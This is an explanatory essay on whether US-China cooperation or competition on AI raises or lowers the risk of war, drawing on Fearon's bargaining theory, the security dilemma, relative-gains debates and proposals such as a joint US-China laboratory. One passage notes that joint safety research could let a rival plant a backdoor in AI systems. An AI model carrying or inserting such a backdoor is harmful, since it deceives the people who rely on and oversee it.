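# US-China cooperation and competition on AI, and the risk of war

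## What cooperation and competition on AI consist of, and how wars start

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). They are nuclear-armed rivals that could go to war, most plausibly over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and that supplies a large share of the world's advanced computer chips. Officials, company heads and scholars in both countries disagree about whether sharing AI technology, or cooperating on it more narrowly, would make such a war less likely.

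Some people think exchange between the US and China on AI lowers the risk of war, because it ties the two countries together and keeps each informed about the other. Others respond that it gives military power to a rival. A third group wants the two countries to compete over the technology and cooperate only against shared dangers, such as accidents and misuse. Each position depends on assumptions about what cooperation is and how wars start, which people often leave unstated.

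### A scale of cooperation

Cooperation on AI ranges from phone calls to shared laboratories. Much of its effect on the risk of war depends on how much better the receiving side becomes at building or using AI. The forms of cooperation can be ranked by this measure on a five-step scale.

Talks and incident alerts transfer the least. Officials tell each other what worries them, or one government warns the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. Many such arrangements are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand each other, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. The US and China have begun to cooperate in this way. They held their first meeting devoted to AI in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

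Countries can go beyond talks by exchanging safety methods, which are ways to test a model, check a claim about it, or stop it from doing harm. The Cold War provides a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Talks and safety exchanges together make up risk-reduction cooperation, which aims only to prevent accidents, misunderstanding or misuse.

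Open research and visiting scientists transfer more knowledge between the two countries. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, Bucknall and colleagues report, and this collaboration has had large effects. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning, and the laboratory's first head later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Ideas and people moved in both directions, and nobody could have predicted which country would gain more.

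Buyers of chips or of access to models can use them immediately. Selling access to a model can also give away more than the seller intended, because a customer can train its own model on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, become available to every country at the same time.

In joint development, the highest level of cooperation, partners share the cost, the staff and the result, as the United States and Russia did on the International Space Station. Research, sales and joint development are all forms of technology exchange, which is the flow of technical goods, knowledge or people between countries.

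The steps overlap more than the scale suggests. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of doing even safety research with a rival: it can advance the world's most capable models, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a backdoor. For example, training models on human feedback began as a safety technique but also improved their performance. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon also draw on knowledge that governments guard. Based on these risks, the paper rates research on verifying claims about AI systems and the writing of common protocols as easier to share than infrastructure and joint evaluations. This ranking is expert judgement, and no one has measured how much such work leaks. Still, it is a good reason to ask what the partners in any "safety" project would hand over.

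Much of the public quarrel comes from people meaning different things by cooperation. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026), published in September shortly before a planned meeting between President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, collected several calls for cooperation. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, thought it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, wanted more dialogue. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and in the same essay urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. These positions are consistent, because he wanted the countries to cooperate on reducing risk without exchanging technology. But a limit that an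 American considers necessary for safe cooperation can look to Beijing like a refusal to cooperate, and a Chinese state newspaper read the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### The tools of competition

Some tools of competition slow the rival down. Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods and knowledge to particular countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. They mostly cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and the US has applied them to advanced chips with the stated aim of protecting an American lead in AI. Investment rules restrict the flow of money between countries. A US government committee reviews foreign purchases of American firms for security risks, and other rules cover American investment abroad. Visa limits keep out selected students and scientists, who would otherwise take home skills that aren't written down. Under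 research security rules, universities check before a project starts whether a foreign partner has military links or is on a sanctions list. Companies also set their own restrictions. For example, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI both limit access to their models in China.

Other tools speed up a state's own AI development, such as funding for research, data centres and chip factories. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches humans at most mental work (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Military adoption means using AI in the armed forces for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, choosing targets and controlling weapons. It matters separately because a country can lead in civilian models and still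 be slow to bring them into its armed forces, or the reverse.

In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI by months. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent and counted 50 notable American models to China's 30, while China led in research publications, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The size of the lead depends on the task and the month. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind in hacking ability. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models, as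 Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Its successor, released in October, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new hacking tests, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute. China also has dozens of strong developers, which Gul (2026) compares with three American champions in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

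### Why states fight when fighting is costly

A gap of a few months, in either direction, does not by itself explain why anyone would start a war. The standard account of why wars start comes from the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway.

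Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, B wins everything with probability 0.4, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A should accept any peaceful share above 0.5, and B should accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both states therefore do better under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than they would by fighting.

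In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, so anything that raises these costs leaves more room for a deal. The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a loss of trade that would rule out a war over fishing rights may matter little when the dispute is over something a government values above almost everything else. A change in the balance of power moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. B has to concede more, but both sides still do better by settling.

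The model assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that the prize can be divided. It leaves out leaders who deceive themselves and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses, though Fearon thinks the second group is very important in practice. He finds three remaining reasons why even careful governments might fight.

**Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. A then demands at least 0.7 and B at least 0.5, which adds up to more than there is to share. At these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides once their estimates add up to more than 1.2. Milder optimism only narrows the range of acceptable deals.

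The two sides can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each gains from exaggerating its strength in a negotiation, so the other has no reason to believe it. Proving its strength can leave a side worse off than staying silent, because the proof may reveal how it plans to win. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good offensive plan. Telling the Russians this might have persuaded them to compromise, but it would also have spoiled the plan.

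AI looks likely to make this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on Fearon's framework by noting that satellites can show how large a data centre is but little about what runs inside it. The essay recommends more transparency, but concedes that a government may become more frightened when it learns how far its rival has got.

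A **commitment problem** can make a deal fail even when both sides know the odds and agree on a fair split, because one of them will later have reason to break it. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength to demand more. Its rival may then start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later, if the coming decline is large enough relative to the losses it would suffer by fighting. In Fearon's version, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

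A large advantage to whoever strikes first creates a related problem. In the example, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. A will now hold back only for a share above 0.65, and B only if A's share stays below 0.55. No split satisfies both, although both would still be better off without a war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this extreme. He thinks they more commonly shrink the range of splits both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error. If A's chances were 0.65 when attacking first and 0.55 when attacked, for instance, the range would shrink by half. Worries that AI could one day find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers are about this kind of advantage, since those weapons let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack.

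The trap also appears when the thing under negotiation is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two went to war. Advanced chips raise the same problem, because conceding them today would strengthen the recipient in the next negotiation. But a rising state can sometimes make itself less alarming by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they allowed each other compensating territory. It is hard to say whether transferring AI technology could serve the same purpose.

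**Indivisible stakes.** If the two sides can't divide what they are fighting over, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon considers this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually add money, link other issues or take turns. When they can't, he argues, the obstacle is usually domestic politics. Taiwan's sovereignty is the obvious candidate for an indivisible stake between the US and China, and neither a chip sale nor a hotline would make it easier to divide.

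Knowing these causes doesn't let us predict when a particular war will start. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient, and that which crises end in fighting is close to random. If he is right, a policy that eases one of the causes can make war less likely, but its effect can't be judged from a single crisis.

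### The security dilemma and inadvertent escalation

Governments also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. He also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain an advantage; if only Russia did, Britain would be in danger; if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building, but left out the case in which neither side built.

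In Jervis's account, the fear of being cheated is what drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a broken agreement can wait to see what its rival does, but one that thinks a single breach would be fatal arms at the first ambiguous sign. The strength of the dilemma over AI therefore depends heavily on whether a lead would be decisive. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, describes a contest in which coming second is intolerable, and people who believe it will find almost any restraint too risky.

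Fearon objects that the security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. Even two frightened, heavily armed states have settlements they would both prefer to war, and the dilemma doesn't explain why they fail to reach one. The objection seems right, but the dilemma is still an important contributing factor, because arms races can shift power quickly and create first-strike advantages, and secrecy adds to each side's uncertainty.

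Inadvertent escalation is a slide into war that neither side intended, through accident, misreading or haste. Some strategists define the term more narrowly, and HCSS's *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022) treats accidental escalation as a separate category. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that nuclear escalation can grow out of conventional fighting without any mindless accident and without anyone preferring a nuclear war. Panda and Acton describe how this could happen in Korea in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. American war plans aim to cut the links between an enemy's leaders and their forces. Kim Jong Un, who has nuclear weapons, could see the loss of those links as the start of an attempt to overthrow him.

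Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI could raise the risk of war by leaving leaders less time to decide and tempting them to trust an AI system's assessment of a crisis. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. The researchers acknowledge that AI might also make decisions more rational, and it is still unknown which effect would be stronger.

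The main arguments about AI and the risk of war each make a claim about one or more of these causes.

| Argument | Cause of war it claims to affect | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in chips and models makes war more expensive | Too narrow a bargaining range | Less risk |
| Scientists who work together learn what the other side can do | Private information | Less risk |
| Sharing AI stops either country from pulling far ahead | Commitment problem | Less risk |
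| Exchange strengthens a rival's armed forces | Commitment problem | More risk |
| Racing and denial frighten the country that is behind | Commitment problem, security dilemma | More risk |
| Limits on military AI that each side can check | Private information, security dilemma | Less risk |
| Hotlines, incident alerts and human control of nuclear weapons | Inadvertent escalation | Less risk |

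## The case that exchanging technology lowers the risk of war

The most ambitious case for exchange comes from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they propose that the United States and China build their best AI together, so that neither can use it to dominate the other. They argue that peace on AI would bring many benefits and require giving up only a chance to rule the world.

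Chinese officials ask for something broader and less specific. The Communist Party's newspaper called on Washington to drop its "zero-sum" approach and its restrictions on chips, investment and cloud computing (*Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, People's Daily, 2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, wants the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

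Four arguments support these appeals. Each claims to ease a different cause of war, and each can fail while the others hold.

### War would cost both countries more

Trade in chips, models and services gives both countries something to lose. In a 2025 speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, called economic and trade cooperation the "ballast" of the relationship. People's Daily applies the idea to AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD work with Chinese AI companies, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo has launched what it calls an "AI cloud super factory" with Nvidia.

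A war would end this business, and that extra cost widens the bargaining range. In the earlier example, if lost trade raised each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.15, the range would widen from 0.5–0.7 to 0.45–0.75. The two governments could also be more overconfident and still find a deal, as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to less than 1.3 instead of 1.2.

The argument assumes that both sides would lose a lot in a war compared with what is at stake, and that neither could replace what it lost. The first assumption is doubtful in a war over Taiwan. The second is becoming weaker because China is trying to make its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under American licences (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions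 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits further, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Political scientists disagree about how well trade has kept other rivals at peace, but trade can't restrain the US and China much if both governments are working to reduce it.

### Each side could see what the other can do

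When American and Chinese engineers test the same models and read each other's research, they learn things about the other country's abilities that they could not trust its government to tell them. This would reduce the private information that makes bargaining fail.

Contact could also help a government interpret an accident. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue gives the example of a highly autonomous AI system causing a cyber incident across a border, which the two countries would have to identify as a malfunction, a crime or an act of state. People who knew the other country's systems would be more likely to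 identify the cause correctly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recommends that researchers translate and evaluate each other's work for this reason, and cites the joint American-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission as a precedent.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that what each side learns will reassure it. Scientists mostly see civilian work, while the systems that would matter in a war stay secret. Even accurate information can increase the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are rushing to deploy a dangerous military technology and can move faster by giving up safety. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, openness lowers the risk of disaster in the model,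 except when a small lead is likely to decide the race. That disaster is an accident with the technology rather than a war, so the model tests the argument only indirectly. But the United States and China are months apart in AI, and many people in Washington think a small lead would be decisive, which is the case in which the model finds that openness raises the risk.

### Scientists could urge restraint

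Researchers who meet regularly may come to agree about the dangers of their work. If their governments trust them, they can press for restraint at home, and each government can hope that the other is hearing the same advice. That would ease the security dilemma, because leaders would have some reason to see the other side's ambiguous moves as defensive.

Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War. *Competition or Cooperation?*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, says that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to send scientists to work on joint projects, and that these contacts helped ease disagreements over nuclear disarmament. In a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), American, Chinese and other scientists likewise said that coordination between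 scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

Some of the Chinese experts who favor restraint on AI have access to the country's top leaders. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI, names several in *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024). They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024. Brakel also names opponents of restraint, including the science minister, Yin Hejun, and hopes that international meetings will strengthen those who favor it.

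This argument depends on leaders listening when restraint would require them to give something up. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their countries would alert each other to serious AI incidents, but that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Scientists can also build these relationships at meetings without exchanging technology, so the argument supports contact more than technology exchange.

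### Neither side would fear the other's sudden lead

The last argument is that exchanging technology would ease the commitment problem. If advanced AI would give one country a decisive military advantage, the country behind has a motive to attack while it still can. Brakel thinks China and Russia would probably attack to stop the United States from becoming a permanent hegemon. If both rivals got the technology at the same time, the balance of power would stay roughly the same and neither would gain by attacking early.

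*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) uses a ten-mile footrace to explain why governments should want this outcome. The winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may be wise to run. Two runners who are both at the starting line should call off the race. Suppose that, for each runner, winning is worth 50, dying is worth −500, and cancelling is worth 0. At even odds, the expected value of running is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 500 = −225. Running is better than cancelling only for a runner who is more than about 91 per cent sure of winning.

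Proponents of exchanging technology accept that a bigger lead in AI may bring a disproportionately bigger reward, in which case a country well ahead should race harder. But they argue that when two countries are level, a small step forward is worth little and the rival can match it.

However, this reasoning also gives a country that is confident in its lead a reason to keep racing. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A seven-month lead may not put the United States anywhere near the finish, but a government that believes it has nearly won has no reason to stop.

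The argument also depends on a decisive advantage being possible, or at least on governments expecting one. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AI with broadly human abilities would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. If both countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, falling behind in AI would be less frightening and an early attack would make little sense. Beijing may also not see the contest as one for decisive advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

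A more limited trade might be easier to keep. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their 2022 draft compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to seek the weapons. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses by breaking it. But when coming first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Goldstein and Salib expect a truce to become more attractive as the race gets closer. Both can be true, because a country that has almost caught up might refuse to renounce a technology and still agree to share it.

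### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to jointly own the best AI laboratory in the world, so that each knows it has access to the frontier. They consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because giving up frontier models would mean losing cures, scientific discoveries and economic growth, whereas countries that give up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. They also reject relying on a promise to share every new model. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing would let the country behind catch up at once, but either side could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

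The proposed joint laboratory would be called OpenSeek, after OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It would combine the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading laboratory from each country, under one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits through tax. They would also direct their AI investment to OpenSeek so that it could offer the highest pay and build the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into a version to suit each country's politics and values.

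The two countries would also have to split the computing power used to run the models about equally. A country gains little from having the same model as its rival if it can run only a tiny fraction as many copies. Goldstein and Salib also expect a safety benefit, because a laboratory with no rival to beat could take more care to keep its systems under control.

Proponents of a joint laboratory argue that neither side could cheat undetected, because the most powerful systems will need industrial facilities too large to hide. DeepSeek built a strong model with relatively little computing power, but proponents point out that the same methods would produce a better one on a larger cluster. The need for large facilities would make a very large programme hard to conceal, but a training run inside an ordinary commercial data centre would be easier to hide. A team with a better method might also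 overtake the joint laboratory without needing the most chips.

Goldstein and Salib think that the two governments could manage with limited inspections, because only the best models matter strategically. But a government needs to know what every other capable laboratory is doing to be sure that nobody has a better model than OpenSeek's. The Chinese and American companies left out of the merger would have strong reasons to keep competing.

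Their precedent for verification is New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces and let each side check the other's. They acknowledge that these checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, but argue that this makes it more important for the United States and China to calm their other disputes, including the one over Taiwan. The concession damages their case, because the laboratory is meant to keep the peace when relations are bad, and the precedent suggests that its safeguards would fail then.

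Neither essay explains what would happen if the partnership ended. The researchers would go home with what they had learned, each government would keep the latest model, and the country better able to build on that knowledge and the model would pull ahead. Each side would have reason to prepare for the split while the laboratory was still running. Critics of joint projects also expect theft. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) cites a 2006 agreement that put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme, after which entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data.

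Equal models would not guarantee equal military power either. Each government could secretly adapt its version for its armed forces. Equal power would also require the country with more chips to give some up or leave them idle, but Washington is restricting even the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Goldstein and Salib show that cheating would be risky for the cheater, but they don't show that the other side would detect it in time. They say that coming second could mean annihilation. A government that believed this could tolerate very little doubt about what its partner was doing, so it would find the laboratory hard to trust, even though the same stakes make the laboratory attractive.

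### What the advocates want to exchange

Few other supporters of cooperation go nearly as far. People's Daily comes closest, since it objects to controls on chips, investment and cloud services. But it argues mainly on economic grounds, saying that the two countries have complementary strengths, that China offers American companies a large market, and that collaboration speeds up innovation. It doesn't argue that exchange would prevent a war. Chinese appeals for cooperation can also be a defence against American accusations. When American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness and said the two countries should cooperate more, as Wan and Feng (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua.

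*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by Edemilson Paraná in Beijing Review, addresses conflict more directly. It describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Paraná doesn't expect the competition to soften. He wants regular talks, warnings about incidents and a shared understanding of where humans must stay in control, to prevent escalation beyond what either government intends.

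Chinese scholars also tend to leave the most sensitive technology out of their proposals. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), Sun Chenghao, another researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He would start by asking other nuclear powers to accept human control of nuclear weapons, and by running joint civilian projects on matters such as disaster management and infectious disease. He hopes the two countries will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Xiao limits her proposals to safety: expert dialogues, discussion of testing methods, communication about incidents and confidence-building measures.

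Zhang's article in Yicai Global proposes a written division between "competitive red lines and a cooperation list". Military AI, tools for attacking critical infrastructure and advanced chip design would stay strictly restricted. The two countries would work together on safety, technical standards and basic science, including weather forecasting, energy storage materials and mathematics. They would also recognise each other's safety tests, so that a company could sell in both markets without meeting two sets of rules.

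Western advocates are similarly divided. The article in The Batch favours wide sharing and compares AI to electricity, which countries shared despite its military uses. Brakel wants meetings between the two countries' safety experts and international limits on AI development, but doesn't ask for shared models or chips. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, suggests exchanging red-teaming methods for dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. In red teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful.

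The two governments have so far agreed only to the narrower kind of cooperation. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent expected them to share good practice in testing models before release, and said after the leaders met in November that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Such talks can help each side understand the other and keep their experts in contact. Two other benefits claimed for exchange, making war more expensive and stopping either country from pulling ahead, would require the countries to share much more.

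## The case that exchange strengthens a rival and makes war more likely

Opponents of exchange also want to prevent a war. They think China is less likely to attack Taiwan while the United States is clearly stronger, and they expect that strength to depend increasingly on AI. If they are right, a joint laboratory or unrestricted trade in chips would weaken one of the main deterrents to war.

### How sharing could lead to war

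AI is a dual-use technology. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find them in a power grid's, and chips that train a translation system can also train one that picks out warships in satellite images. A seller can't provide the civilian uses without the military ones. China's government also has a policy of moving civilian advances into its armed forces. If exchange strengthens those forces, the military gap between the two countries narrows, which could make war more likely.

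A stronger China would find an attack on Taiwan more tempting. Suppose that the present arrangement gives China 0.15 of what is in dispute and the American side 0.85, and that war would cost each side 0.1. If China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, less than the 0.15 it already has. If its chance rises to 35 per cent, fighting is worth 0.25, and Beijing does better by attacking. Both sides would still prefer a new division that gave China between 0.25 and 0.45 to war. But Washington and Taipei would have to concede something they now hold, and sovereignty is hard to divide.

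A narrower gap between the two sides would also make the outcome of a war harder to predict. When one side is far ahead, both can see who would win. The US might put its chance of winning at 90 per cent and China its own at 15, a total of 105 per cent. At these costs, a deal can satisfy both sides only if the total is no more than 120 per cent. If the forces are nearly level, the US might put its chance at 65 per cent and China its own at 60. The total is then 125 per cent and bargaining fails, although each side is only a little too confident.

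How much exchange matters depends on how close China already is to attacking. In the example, Beijing gains by fighting once its chance of winning passes 25 per cent. If China's losses from a war were 0.3, the threshold would be 45 per cent, and a modest gain in strength would not make fighting worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much a shipment of chips or a shared model would change China's chance of winning.

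### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of moving civilian advances into the armed forces is called military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chair of a new commission to direct it. Companies, universities and arms makers are supposed to share research, equipment and staff so that the military can use work it did not pay for.

The best public evidence of what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants comes from its purchasing records. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of PLA procurement documents and found that the military was trying to adopt AI in command, communications, cyber operations and other areas, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

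The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2026 that the PLA is seeking Nvidia chips for "intelligentised warfare". AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) explains that the PLA uses this term for putting AI into weapons, command, logistics and the steps between finding a target and hitting it. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought advanced Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. A Chinese university under American sanctions recently obtained some of these chips and rented more computing power. The commission thinks China is still well short of computing power, mainly because of American export controls.

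These records are much better evidence that the PLA wants American chips than of what the chips have done for it. A purchase request doesn't prove that the goods arrived or that anyone used them well. The policy's existence also suggests that Chinese companies and the armed forces did not work together closely enough without it.

Civilian technology also reaches the American armed forces, and some people want them to get more of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that American AI laboratories have "a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". Exchange could therefore strengthen both countries' forces, and much of the dispute is about which country would gain more.

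### Relative gains

A country can turn down a deal that would make it better off, because the deal would help its rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed it in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival's gain exceeds its own, where k is the weight it puts on that gap. If the United States gains 3 from an exchange of AI technology and China gains 5, the deal's value to the United States is 3 − 2k. If refusing is worth 0, the United States accepts when k is below 1.5 and refuses when k is higher. China would accept at any k, because it gains more than the United States.

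The formula allows some exchange between rivals. If the United States gained 3 and China gained 3.5, Washington would accept until k reached 6. If China paid compensation that made the gains 4 each, k would not matter. The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows V and W in advance, as Microsoft's laboratory in China showed.

Critics of Grieco asked what determines k, the weight states put on relative gains. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), built a model in which states care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains more today may be able to use its advantage to attack later. If an attacker's losses in war would be small enough for it to come out ahead, states can't sustain cooperation that benefits one much more than the other. They can sustain it if those losses would be too large. In this model, the concern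 for relative gains comes from the threat of force, so it should fade where force is not a realistic option.

American policy in November 2026 fits this account. Washington and Beijing were working on mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That same month, the US tightened its limits on chips. The two governments can care little about which side gains more from trade in farm goods, but a great deal when the trade is in processors that might guide missiles.

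Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains also weakens as the number of competitors grows, because a state that refuses a good deal with one partner falls behind all the others that accept such deals. His result applies little to frontier models, where the contest is close to the two-country case in which he agrees that relative gains impede cooperation. It applies more to technology that China could get from someone else, because the United States would lose the benefit of a deal by refusing it, and China would still get the technology.

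Grieco answered his critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons to worry about a rival's gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to. Their disagreement matters less for the US and China than for most pairs of countries, because they are two dominant competitors that might fight.

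### The Americans who want a clear lead

Aschenbrenner makes the most ambitious case for an American lead. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. By his account, the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

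Aschenbrenner's plan is for the US to keep a "healthy lead" of about two years, so that it could pause for several months at a critical moment to make its systems safer. Once it was clear that the US would win, Washington would offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. He thinks a treaty before that point would probably fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it for a few months.

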